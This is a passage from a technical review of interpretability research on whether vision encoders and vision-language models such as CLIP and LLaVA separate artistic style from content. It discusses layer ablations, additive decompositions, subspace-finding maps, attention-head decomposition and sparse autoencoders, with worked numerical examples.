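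This makes a fall in nearest-neighbour scores at the last token ambiguous. If the prompt asked for the medium and offered lettered options, nearest neighbours in the middle layers would presumably share a medium, while those in the late layers would share an answer letter. A researcher who looked only at the late layers could report that the decoder had suppressed style when it had in fact converted style into an answer. Palacios and colleagues found such a conversion on other multiple-choice benchmarks. A linear classifier could identify the correct answer from the middle layers onward about as accurately as the complete model. The logit lens, which translates a layer's vector directly into scores for output words, could do so only in later layers.

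Palacios and colleagues also intervened to find out which layers matter. In attention knockout, they blocked attention from text tokens to image tokens. In layer skipping, they also copied the image vectors past a range of layers without processing them. Skipping the first six layers kept average performance on six benchmarks above 90% of normal, where 0% is performance with the image removed from every layer. Removing the image from only the last layers made no difference. Removing it from five consecutive layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision.

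OneVision also seems to process the image before passing the results to the text, whereas LLaVA does both at once. Between about layers 6 and 12, OneVision still worked without attention from text to image, but not without the processing of the image tokens.

A training experiment points to the same region. Palacios and colleagues repeated LLaVA's instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer questions about images, but updated only decoder layers 6 to 16. The resulting model reached 98.9% of the fully tuned model's performance, compared with 93.7% when they tuned all the other decoder layers instead.

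The interventions imply that a high probe score for style at image tokens in late layers is weak evidence that the model uses that information. On these benchmarks, the model had already extracted the information needed for its answer from the image tokens before those layers. The results are averages, so they don't show whether this happens at the same layers for questions about style as for questions about objects.

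Content may dominate the middle layers because instruction tuning aligns images with captions there. Palacios and colleagues replaced the image in each question with a caption and used information imbalance to compare the neighbourhoods of the last-token vectors for the two versions. In the middle layers, these neighbourhoods were much more similar after instruction tuning than before. Captions usually name objects and seldom describe brushwork, so this alignment probably favours content. That is an inference from their result, since they did not compare captions with and without descriptions of style.

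### How far prompts change the cue

Behavioural tests show whether the decoder changes the balance between shape and texture that it gets from the encoder. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested a wide range of models from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). They measured shape bias, the share of recognised cues that were shape rather than texture, both when models chose from lettered class names and when they wrote a short description.

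| Model or task | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60% |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 61.6% on average |
| Vision-language models, description | 63.9% on average |
| People | 96% |

The averages cover the models that could do both tasks. In multiple choice, individual models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. Gavrikov and colleagues emphasise that most of the models favoured shape more than CLIP did. But the models don't all use that version of CLIP, and a comparison of 11 of them with their own encoders shows no consistent direction. Only four differences were statistically significant. Shape bias was higher than the encoder's in LLaVA-1.5-13B (by 4.2 points) and one version of InstructBLIP (by 7.4 points), and lower in LLaVA-NeXT-34B (by 3.9 points) and Emu2-Chat (by 9.5 points). These results are hard to reconcile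 with a general rule that language strengthens shape against texture. They don't directly contradict Cheng and Jing, because shape and texture both identify objects in these images and so count as content.

Gavrikov and colleagues report that the encoder's vectors contained both shape and texture cues, but the language model tended to suppress one, so an answer mentioned only the shape or only the texture. This is more consistent with the decoder selecting which cue to output than with it having lost the ability to detect texture.

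Prompts could influence whether a model answered by shape or by texture. Gavrikov and colleagues tried instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." They also had another language model repeatedly write new instructions, with feedback on the shape bias and accuracy that each had produced. Prompts alone moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% without much effect on accuracy. If a model recognised one of the two cues in 80 of every 100 images, it would answer by shape in between 39 and 58 of them. Prompts succeeded more often in pushing a model towards texture than towards shape, and even the highest shape bias they produced was far below the human 96%.

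### When the prompt comes before the image

Newer models can take the text before the image, which lets the prompt alter the image tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with simple pictures of coloured shapes, such as a red heart beside a green triangle.

For each colour and shape $a$, they computed a concept vector from 1,000 images without any text in front:

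$$v_a = \bar{h}_a - \bar{h}$$

Here $\bar{h}_a$ is the average vector of objects that have the attribute and $\bar{h}$ is the average over all objects. The projection of an object's vector onto $v_a$ measures how strongly the model represents that attribute. Compared with a prompt that only described the objects, the prompt "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" increased projections onto the objects' shapes and hardly changed those onto their colours. A prompt about colour had the reverse effect.

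A prompt could amplify an attribute without naming it. When Song and colleagues asked what was to the left of a blue square, projections onto the colour and shape of the object on the left became stronger in the late layers. Projections onto colours and shapes absent from the picture changed much less.

To test whether the late changes affect the answer, they froze the image vectors of the object in question from some layer onward. They then compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right attribute and for that of the other object:

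$$\text{Gap} = M(a_{\text{ref}}) - M(a_{\text{other}})$$

If the left object is red and the other is yellow, the gap is the score for "red" minus the score for "yellow". Freezing reduced the gap for both colour and shape at every starting layer, even the last ones. Song and colleagues conclude that the amplification contributes to the answer. But freezing also blocks every other update to those vectors, so the missing amplification may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

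Palacios and colleagues could remove the image in the last layers without harm. This seems to conflict with the effect of those layers, but the two teams measured different things in different models. A gap that shrinks from 5 to 4 lowers the model's confidence without changing its answer, so a benchmark that counts correct answers would not show the change.

These experiments give the clearest example of a prompt changing the balance between visual attributes inside a decoder. Colour is one component of style, but in a picture of a red heart, red is a property of the heart rather than of the way the picture is rendered. Song and colleagues did not test prompts about texture, line or brushwork, which would require pictures of the same scene rendered in several ways.

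## Finding separate subspaces for style and content

A linear probe can show that an encoder's vectors contain information about style, but not that style is separable from content. To test for separation, researchers look for one subspace for style and another for content. An encoder could produce such subspaces most simply by adding a fixed vector for an image's style to a fixed vector for its content.

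### The additive model and its interaction term

In a crossed image set, let $h_{cs}$ be the vector for content $c$ in style $s$. It always has the form

$$h_{cs} = \mu + a_c + b_s + r_{cs}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors, $a_c$ is the average vector for content $c$ minus $\mu$, and $b_s$ is the average vector for style $s$ minus $\mu$. The last term, $r_{cs}$, is the interaction, which is whatever the other three terms leave out. If it is zero, turning a photograph into an engraving moves every picture's vector by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the picture shows.

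The size of the interaction measures how entangled style and content are:

$$\text{interaction share} = \frac{\sum_{c,s} \lVert r_{cs} \rVert^2}{\sum_{c,s} \lVert h_{cs} - \mu \rVert^2}$$

When every combination of content and style appears equally often, the variation due to content, style and their interaction adds up to the total, so the interaction share lies between 0 and 1. Papers usually report the additive share, $R^2$, which is 1 minus the interaction share.

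Suppose an encoder represents each picture as three numbers. The first is −1 for a cat and 1 for a guitar, the second is −1 for a photograph and 1 for an engraving, and the third is the product of the first two. Averaging over styles gives the first number as the content part, and averaging over contents gives the second as the style part. The third number comes entirely from the interaction between content and style, and it accounts for one third of the variation.

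Rendering the cat as an engraving moves its vector by (0, 2, −2), and doing the same to the guitar moves its vector by (0, 2, 2). These movements are at right angles, so the edit has no common direction. But a probe that uses only the second number identifies the medium every time. A large interaction therefore doesn't rule out a clean style subspace if the interaction lies in other directions, which a researcher can discard.

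A small interaction share can still be much larger than the style share. If content accounts for 90% of the variation, interaction for 9% and style for 1%, the additive share is 91%, but the interaction share is nine times the style share. The interaction share also includes accidental changes, such as a coffee cup that an image generator added while changing the style.

Simple averages no longer work when some combinations of style and content are missing. If a set shows the guitar only in dark styles, the guitar's average will include some darkness. To deal with this, *TRACE* subtracts its current estimates of the style effects before averaging by content, then subtracts the content effects before averaging by style, and repeats. It then finds the main directions of the content effects and removes them from the style effects. This last step makes the resulting subspaces perpendicular, so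 they are not evidence that CLIP itself arranges style and content at right angles.

### Reading content when the directions overlap

Even without any interaction, the style and content directions may not be perpendicular. Suppose content moves the vector along $u = (1, 0)$ and style moves it along $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A picture with a content value of 2 and a style value of 1 then has the vector

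$$h = 2u + 1v = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

There are three obvious ways to read the content value from $h$:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the component along $u$ | 2.6 |
| Project out $v$, then take the component along $u$ | 1.28 |
| Multiply by the oblique read-out $(1, -0.75)$ | 2 |

The first result is 0.6 too high because the style vector points partly along $u$. The second contains no style because the projection subtracts $(h \cdot v)v = 2.2v$, which leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$. But $u$ also points partly along $v$, so the projection removes a share of the content signal equal to the squared cosine between $u$ and $v$, or 36%.

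The third method works because $(1, -0.75)$ is perpendicular to $v$ and its dot product with $u$ is exactly 1. So the best direction for reading content differs from the direction in which content moves the vector.

After the projection, the measured content is always 64% of its true value, so a new probe trained on the projected vectors would learn to scale it back up. The later layers of a frozen model would not make this correction, so the model may get worse at naming objects after a researcher projects out style, even though a probe can still identify the objects perfectly. StyleDecoupler's partial subtraction of a content direction can weaken style in the same way.

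The oblique read-out has a drawback too, because its length of 1.25 makes random noise in the vector 25% larger. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ were 0.99, the length would be about 7.1. A linear read-out can separate any two directions that aren't identical, but it becomes very sensitive to noise as the directions get closer together.

### Why new combinations might require perpendicular directions

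An encoder trained on photographs of cats and guitars and on engravings of cats should ideally also handle an engraving of a guitar. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that an encoder can reliably handle new combinations only if its vectors are additive, with perpendicular directions for different concepts.

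Their proof concerns concepts with two values each and a linear read-out trained on a fixed encoder's vectors. It makes three demands:

- The read-out can distinguish every combination of concepts.
- After training on any permitted subset of combinations, the read-out is correct on all of them.
- Read-outs trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every image.

With $k$ concepts, the permitted subsets are either all those with $2^{k-1}+1$ combinations, or those made up of a starting combination and $k$ others that each change one concept. For one content concept and one style concept, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. By the theorem, the four vectors then form a rectangle.

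An example with the vectors $u$ and $v$ shows why a slanted parallelogram fails. The photographed cat is at (0, 0), the engraved cat at (0.6, 0.8), the photographed guitar at (2, 0) and the engraved guitar at (2.6, 0.8). Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between classes. If the engraved cat is missing from training, the boundary between cats and guitars is the vertical line halfway between 0 and 2. If the engraved guitar is missing, the closest cat and guitar are the engraved cat and the photographed guitar, so the boundary runs between them and tilts. In a rectangle, the boundary is the same whichever corner is missing.

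Both boundaries in this example still classify all four pictures correctly, but the third demand is not met because the two read-outs differ in confidence. Uselis and colleagues call this demand an idealisation. An encoder with slanted directions can therefore still handle new combinations well, and "requires" applies only to the ideal case.

They then measured how close CLIP, SigLIP (another contrastive model) and DINO encoders come to this ideal, using image sets in which factors such as shape, size, position and colour vary independently. One of these was dSprites, a set of simple shapes. They kept only the directions that linear probes used and rescaled them so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate. The additive model then had an $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so 40% to 60% of the variation in these directions was not additive.

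*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports higher $R^2$ values for a different kind of sum, in which each object in a scene contributes one vector. For CLIP, the values were 0.75 and 0.84 for images and 0.90 and 0.92 for text. Sums of parts can therefore describe CLIP's vectors well, but an object's vector may combine its content and its appearance.

Directions for different concepts were closer to perpendicular than one might expect from the additive scores. Their cosine averaged about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialised encoder. Directions within the same concept had an average similarity of about 0.53 to 0.55.

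Uselis and colleagues also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on combinations left out of training. The probes did better with encoders that had higher additive scores. This supports the theory, although a stronger encoder could improve both additivity and probe performance without one causing the other.

These factors do not include artistic style. Changing a shape's colour or position leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, while turning a photograph into an engraving changes nearly every edge and surface. The interaction could therefore be larger for style.

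### The same edit in different scenes

Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *StyleComposer*, tested colour and texture edits directly in CLIP's image vectors. They wanted to generate images that take their colour, texture and layout from separate reference images. Controlling these in CLIP's space would be easiest if the same edit always moved an image's vector in the same direction.

They generated five scenes: a lighthouse, a cat, a village, a vase of flowers and a ship. For colour, they rotated the hues of each picture in 23 steps. For texture, they generated each scene again in 12 styles, including mosaic, embroidery and ukiyo-e, while keeping the scene description, palette description and random seed fixed. They recorded the direction in which each edit moved the picture's CLIP vector and averaged these directions for each scene. Finally, they compared the averages between scenes:

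| Edit | Mean cosine between scenes | Range over the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.37 | 0.20 to 0.58 |

In a perfectly additive space, replacing "photograph" with "mosaic" would move every scene by the same vector, and the texture score would be close to 1. Unrelated directions would score close to 0. Lee and colleagues conclude that the edits depend too much on the scene for CLIP's space to offer reusable controls.

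The colour result is weaker evidence than it appears because the scenes started with different palettes. For example, the lighthouse was teal and orange, while the cat picture was green and pink. Averaging over nearly a full circle of hues roughly cancels out every colour except the original, so the average movement points away from the starting palette. That direction would differ between scenes even if the encoder were perfectly additive.

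The texture result doesn't have this problem, since every scene started as a photograph and changed to the same 12 styles. If each scene's movement is a shared part plus an unrelated part of its own, a cosine of 0.37 means the shared part makes up about 37% of the squared length. Some of the rest may come from the generator, which could have changed the cat's shape when redrawing it as origami. Five scenes is a small sample, but the texture score stayed between 0.29 and 0.44 whichever scene was left out.

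Lee and colleagues found that colour is arranged much more neatly in the compressed image format used by the generator Flux, which stores 16 numbers for each position in the image. Three directions, which they found using plain coloured squares, captured 93% of the change from colour edits. The same three captured 56% of the change from texture edits after they had matched the palettes. How separable colour is therefore depends on the representation. Storing colour in the same way for every scene is more useful for a format designed to reconstruct pixels than for CLIP.

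A low cosine over the whole vector doesn't rule out a useful subspace. The three-number encoder described earlier would score 0 on the test by Lee and colleagues, even though its second number contains the style exactly. So the CLIP test doesn't necessarily contradict *AIComposer* (2025), which claims that a linear operation can easily separate the style and content components of CLIP's features. Testing for a subspace requires a method that can discard the other directions.

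### Two earlier methods for finding subspaces

Ngweta, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Disentanglement of Style and Content in Visual Representations*, assumed that an encoder's vector is a linear mixture of hidden style and content factors. Their method, PISCO, uses pairs of original and edited pictures. For each style, a regression finds the direction that best predicts whether a picture has been edited. For content, the method keeps the top eigenvectors of

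$$\frac{U^\top U}{n(m+1)} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta^\top \Delta}{mn}$$

where $U$ contains the vectors of all the pictures, $\Delta$ contains the differences between edited and original vectors, $n$ is the number of original pictures and $m$ is the number of styles. The first term favours directions in which pictures differ a lot. The second penalises directions that change with style, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

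Ngweta and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, using style transfer to restyle photographs to match pictures such as a Picasso-style drawing of a dog. Discarding the style directions raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs from 44.5% to 50.0% on test photographs in that style. On two similar styles that they had not used to find the directions, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 51.8% and from 47.4% to 51.4%.

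Accuracy on the original photographs was about 75%, so most of the accuracy lost to stylisation was not recovered. Either the content directions still changed with style, or style transfer had made some of the objects unrecognisable. The second possibility would limit any method that works on the vectors.

*Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses words instead of edited pictures to find subspaces in CLIP. The method is based on the idea that nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe their appearance. It finds a noun subspace by looking for directions in which the vectors for about 112,000 nouns vary a lot but those for adjectives, verbs and adverbs vary little. It finds an adjective subspace in the same way.

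CLIP's vector for an artist's name can make an image generator produce both portraits of the artist and imitations of the artist's work. Removing the noun subspace from this vector left the imitations, while removing the adjective subspace left the portraits. The learned subspaces also improved CLIP's classification accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets.

This is direct evidence from a vision-language model, but the division between adjectives and nouns doesn't match the one between style and content. For example, "snowy" is an adjective, although snow is part of what a picture shows, and "engraving" and "watercolour" are nouns that name media. The artist examples are pictures from a generator, and they don't show how often the style subspace retrieves the right style when the subject changes.

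### Sorting, rotating and stretching the vectors

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ran a more systematic test on a crossed image set. They learned a matrix $Q$ that rearranges an encoder's vector into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_{\text{content}},\ z_{\text{style}},\ z_{\text{residual}}]$$

The residual block holds everything assigned to neither of the other two. They compared three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last:

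- A permutation only sorts the existing numbers into blocks, so it can succeed only if individual neurons specialise in style or content.
- An orthogonal map can also rotate the vectors. It finds style and content if they lie in perpendicular subspaces, even when every neuron responds to both.
- An invertible map can stretch and shear the vectors as well, so it can separate subspaces that meet at a slant.

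In the two-dimensional example, the following invertible map recovers both values exactly:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q\begin{pmatrix} 2.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

No rotation can do this, because rotations preserve the angle between $u$ and $v$.

Saha and colleagues trained the maps on minimal pairs, pairs of pictures that share either content or style but not both. For a Cubist picture of a café, the content partner is the same café in another style, and the style partner is a different scene in the same Cubist style. The content loss is a close variant of InfoNCE that uses only the content block and replaces the second copy with the content partner. The style loss does the same with the style block and the style partner. Training minimises the sum of the two losses while the encoder stays frozen.

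The training images were made by applying the styles of 800 paintings to 800 photographs, using a style-transfer procedure like the one for Stylized-ImageNet. The test set paired each of 100 other photographs with each of 100 other paintings, giving 10,000 images. Each test image shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. Because the test photographs and paintings were new, a map could not succeed by removing the content of particular training photographs.

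Saha and colleagues then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in both subspaces. The style selectivity ratio is

$$R_s = \frac{\text{share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace}}{\text{share of neighbours with the same style in the content subspace}}$$

The content ratio, $R_c$, makes the corresponding comparison for neighbours with the same content. A ratio of 1 means that the two subspaces don't differ for that property. These are the results for Swin-Base, a vision transformer, using vectors from its second-to-last layer:

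| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Orthogonal | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible | 16.08 | 5.26 |

Sorting the neurons barely separated style from content, so single neurons don't specialise in either. Rotation separated the two moderately well, and the invertible map did best. Saha and colleagues conclude that style and content occupy separable subspaces that are not perpendicular.

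The improvement from rotation to invertible maps may also have another cause. Within a block, an invertible map can enlarge directions that are useful for finding neighbours and shrink the others. That would raise the ratios even if the two subspaces were already perpendicular.

The ratios also obscure a lot of leakage. A style ratio of 16 could mean 80% against 5%, or 32% against 2%. The scores for the single nearest neighbour show the leakage more clearly. With the invertible map, the nearest neighbour in the content subspace matched in style only 14% as often as the one in the style subspace, but the nearest neighbour in the style subspace matched in content 69% as often as the one in the content subspace. The content subspace is fairly free of style, while the style subspace still contains much of the content, as the University of Toronto's style probe did.

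Invertible maps also gave the best separation in the other Swin models, ConvNeXt, VGG and vision transformers, including the self-supervised DINO. The main exception was the ResNet family, where both ratios were only 1.17 for ResNet-50. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly. They also note that the training is sensitive to its settings, so it may have missed a suitable map.

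Saha and colleagues also tested the maps on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. The content subspace favoured shape matches and the style subspace favoured texture matches, but both often found texture matches. Saha and colleagues attribute this partly to the broad texture categories in that test.

Finally, they used the two subspaces to predict brain activity in four people who had viewed 1,000 photographs in a scanner. The style subspace gave better predictions for the early visual areas V1 and V2, which respond to simple local features. The content subspace did better for later areas associated with recognising objects. This suggests that the style subspace mostly holds low-level properties such as colour and texture. The photographs did not vary in artistic style, so the brain data can't show whether the style subspace represents artistic styles such as Cubism.

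### Could a flexible map create the separation?

An invertible map on a long vector has so many adjustable weights that it might impose a separation that the encoder doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

They first retrained the maps on shuffled style and content labels. The selectivity ratios stayed close to 1, so the maps can't separate arbitrary labels in a way that carries over to new images.

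They also tested the method on handwritten digits in 100 styles, trying to put an image's content in one subspace and its digit category in another. An image's content determines its digit, so a real separation is impossible, and the method found none. It did separate content from style on the same images.

The size of the subspaces mattered little as long as neither took up more than about 40% of the dimensions. Some of the maps stretched the vectors severely. A map's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, is 1 for a rotation and 2 for the map in the two-dimensional example, but it reached about 10,000 in some settings. Saha and colleagues report that the separation also appeared at much lower condition numbers, so it doesn't depend on such extreme maps.

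These controls make it unlikely that the maps created the separation. Style could still be a small part of the encoder's vectors, because even a rotation can isolate a tiny component in its own block, and an invertible map can then enlarge it. The shuffled labels can't test for this because they don't correspond to any component, large or small.

The controls also don't show that the separation comes from what the encoder learned. As with the University of Toronto images, recognising the transferred palette and texture may be enough to produce it. Uselis and colleagues' random baseline reached an additive score of up to 0.42, so a better comparison would be the same maps trained on an untrained network's vectors.

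A subspace may also be separable without the model ever using it. Saha and colleagues found an example in small recurrent networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Single directions predicted motion and colour well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.77 and 0.76, but removing them changed the networks' accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing larger subspaces impaired one judgement while mostly sparing the other. For the vision encoders, they measured only which neighbours each subspace retrieved, and they suggest a behavioural test as the next step.

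None of the vision encoders in the experiment learned from language. The ResNets, ConvNeXts, Swin models, VGGs and standard vision transformers learned to classify images, and DINO learned from images alone. The results therefore apply to vision-language models only by analogy. The analogy is plausible for CLIP because its encoder is also a vision transformer, and style could be read from it in the University of Toronto study. But training on captions encourages an encoder to record different properties than training on class labels does, and the CLIP edits by Lee and colleagues suggest that texture and scene interact substantially. Applying the same maps to CLIP's vectors for the 10,000 test images would show whether its style and content are separable in the same sense.

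## Splitting representations into attention heads, sparse features and visual concepts

Saha and colleagues needed labels showing which pictures shared a style to learn their maps. Researchers can also split a model's vectors into many small parts without using style labels, then look at which pictures each part responds to. If a model separates style from content, some parts should respond to engravings whether they show cats, guitars or battles. The parts can be attention heads, which are built into the model's architecture, or features and concepts, which an algorithm learns from the vectors.

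### CLIP's image vector as a sum

Each attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. A head computes its own weights for how much to take from each position, passes what it takes through its own linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to write CLIP's image vector as a sum:

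$$M(I) = z_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l$$

Here $c_{i,l,h}$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ moves from position $i$ to the CLS token, and $m_l$ is the contribution of the feed-forward network in layer $l$. $z_0$ is the CLS token's starting value. All terms include CLIP's final projection, so they lie in the same space as the caption vectors.

Summing the $c_{i,l,h}$ over all positions gives each head's contribution, and summing them over all layers and heads gives each patch's contribution. A caption's score splits in the same way. For example, if the dot product between an image's vector and the vector for the caption "an engraving" is 0.20, one head might contribute 0.12, another 0.03 and everything else 0.05.

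To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced some of them with their averages over the ImageNet photographs, a procedure called mean-ablation. Mean-ablating the terms from every feed-forward network in the large version of CLIP lowered its object-naming accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Mean-ablating the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. Nearly all the direct contribution came from those last four layers, which have a total of 64 heads.

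These figures leave out indirect effects. If an early layer detects hatching and a late head copies the result to the CLS token, the figures attribute the whole contribution to the late head. The sum therefore shows which heads deliver information to the final vector, but not where CLIP detects hatching.

### Describing each head in words

Gandelsman and colleagues next gave each of the 64 heads a list of captions, using an algorithm they call TextSpan. It starts with 3,498 general image descriptions written by ChatGPT and works as follows:

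1. Take the dot product of each description's vector with the head's output for many images, and measure how much the result varies from image to image.
2. Choose the description with the largest variance.
3. Subtract its direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

A description must distinguish between images to explain anything about what the head does, and a large variance in its scores shows that it does. The subtraction stops the algorithm from choosing "a red image" and "an image in red" one after the other.

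For some heads, the top descriptions had an obvious theme:

| Theme | Some of the head's top five descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Texture | "Artwork with pointillism technique", "Image with houndstooth patterns", "Image with quilted fabric patterns" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |

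The texture head is the most interesting of these for style, but it doesn't separate style from content. Pointillism is a way of painting, whereas houndstooth and quilting are properties of cloth. The head seems to respond to repeated small patterns, whether they belong to the paint or to a jacket in the picture. (Anyone looking for this head should know that the paper's main text places it in layer 23 and its appendix lists the same descriptions under layer 22.)

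Another head in layer 23 comes closer to representing medium. Its top descriptions include a surreal digital collage, a collage of magazine clippings and candid documentary photography, although the highest-ranked is a photo taken in a museum. Other heads have no clear theme, such as one in layer 21 whose descriptions include an underwater scene, overlapping scribbles, a Surrealist artwork, a winter landscape and wildlife.

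Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads lack a clear role. Such a head may not represent any coherent property, the list of descriptions may lack the right one, or several heads may have a role only in combination. The list also affects which roles the heads appear to have. After noticing patterns in the first results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the same kinds, such as colours and letters. A head that responded to hatching could get that label only if the list included something similar.

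As a check, they reduced every head's output to the directions of its 60 descriptions and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was still 72.77%. But this only measures how well the model names objects in photographs, so the discarded directions could have contained information about brushwork.

### What happened when researchers removed heads

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the head roles on Waterbirds, a set that pastes birds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to mistake a land bird on water for a water bird. They read through the descriptions, picked out the heads that seemed to represent location, and mean-ablated them. The large CLIP model's accuracy changed as follows:

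| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Water bird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Land bird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Land bird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Removing the location heads made the background less misleading and left the bird recognisable. Removing ten random heads also raised the lowest score, to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. In the largest CLIP model, the lowest score rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

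Birds and backgrounds are both content, so the result from Gandelsman and colleagues shows that CLIP separates some kinds of content from each other. Their design would also suit style well, because it uses a small set that pairs each kind of bird with each kind of background. A researcher could remove the colour and texture heads and check whether CLIP can no longer tell engravings from photographs but can still tell cats from guitars, a test that Gandelsman and colleagues did not run.

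### Do the roles hold up?

Later work suggests that a head's label is at best a rough guide. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) applied TextSpan to the last four layers of six CLIP models. They labelled a few heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest. Then they checked by hand how many heads had at least three descriptions that fitted the head's label, a fairly lenient test. The share that passed ranged from 14.5% to 56.2% across the models, with the highest value in a large model.

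One of their labels also shows how loosely "style" can apply. Given a photograph of the Taj Mahal, the "style" head retrieved buildings with similar architecture, but a building's architectural style is part of the photograph's content. The head would be useful for identifying Mughal architecture and possibly useless for telling a photograph of the Taj Mahal from a watercolour of it.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi extended the approach to other vision transformers, including DINO, DINOv2 and Swin, in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024). They found no one-to-one match between components and properties such as shape, colour and texture. Many components encoded the same property, and in the larger models some components did not respond strongly to any property individually but encoded properties well together. They therefore scored every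 component on every property instead of giving each one a fixed role.

The unit of specialisation may also be smaller than a head. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (2024) links specialisation to the main directions in which a head's output varies, and presents a method for rescaling each direction separately. If one direction in a head carried texture and another carried objects, removing the whole head would affect both. Removing a head can even improve performance. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), ablating a single head raised CLIP's average retrieval score by up to 1.2%. Interpreting a change in performance after an ablation therefore requires comparing it with the effect of removing other heads.

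Heads in the language decoder can be specialised too. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads in LLaVA-NeXT whose outputs were well described by the model's own vectors for colour words. When they reversed the sign of 16 such heads' outputs, colour words almost disappeared from the model's captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". A standard score for caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value, and reversing random heads had much less effect on the colour words.

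Texture appeared to be spread across more heads. When Basile and colleagues reversed the top 16 heads, accuracy fell sharply on the other image classification datasets they tried but barely changed on a texture dataset. They had to reverse 32 heads to disrupt texture classification. Neither experiment concerns artistic style. The pink is the colour of the sweater, and the colour heads might control the use of colour words without affecting how the model represents a picture's palette.

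### Sparse autoencoders

If one attention head mixes several properties, an algorithm can search for units that separate them better. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary can contain many more features than the vector has numbers, because each image uses only a few features.

Let $v$ be the vector. The autoencoder computes the feature activations $\phi(v)$ and then the reconstruction $\hat{v}$:

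$$\phi(v) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\top (v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^\top \phi(v) + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{dec}^\top$'s transpose, $W_{dec}$, is the direction of one feature, and $b$ is an offset. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(v) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

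As a two-dimensional example, suppose the dictionary contains a cat feature in the direction (1, 0), a guitar feature in the direction (0, 1) and a hatching feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8). An engraved guitar has the vector (0, 1) + (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 1.8). Two pairs of features can reconstruct it exactly: 0.6 of cat and 1.8 of guitar, or 1 of guitar and 1 of hatching. The activations add up to 2.4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the correct description.

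But the loss doesn't reward separating style from content. With room for a fourth feature pointing straight at (0.6, 1.8), the dictionary could represent the engraved guitar with a single activation of about 1.9, instead of two that add up to 2. For features of length 1, a combined feature never needs more total activation than the two separate ones, because the length of a sum of two vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. A separate hatching feature helps only because the autoencoder can reuse it for cats, ships and battles, which leaves more of the dictionary for other things. A very wide dictionary might therefore have features for "engraved guitar" and "engraved cat" but none for engravings in general.

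### Scoring whether a feature has one meaning

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach, Karthik and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's vectors for the ImageNet photographs. Instead of penalizing activations, they allowed only a fixed number of features to be active, usually 20. Some of the autoencoders also had a nested design, in which smaller groups of features have to reconstruct the vector on their own.

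A feature is monosemantic if it responds to only one thing. To measure this, Pach and colleagues compare the images that activate a feature:

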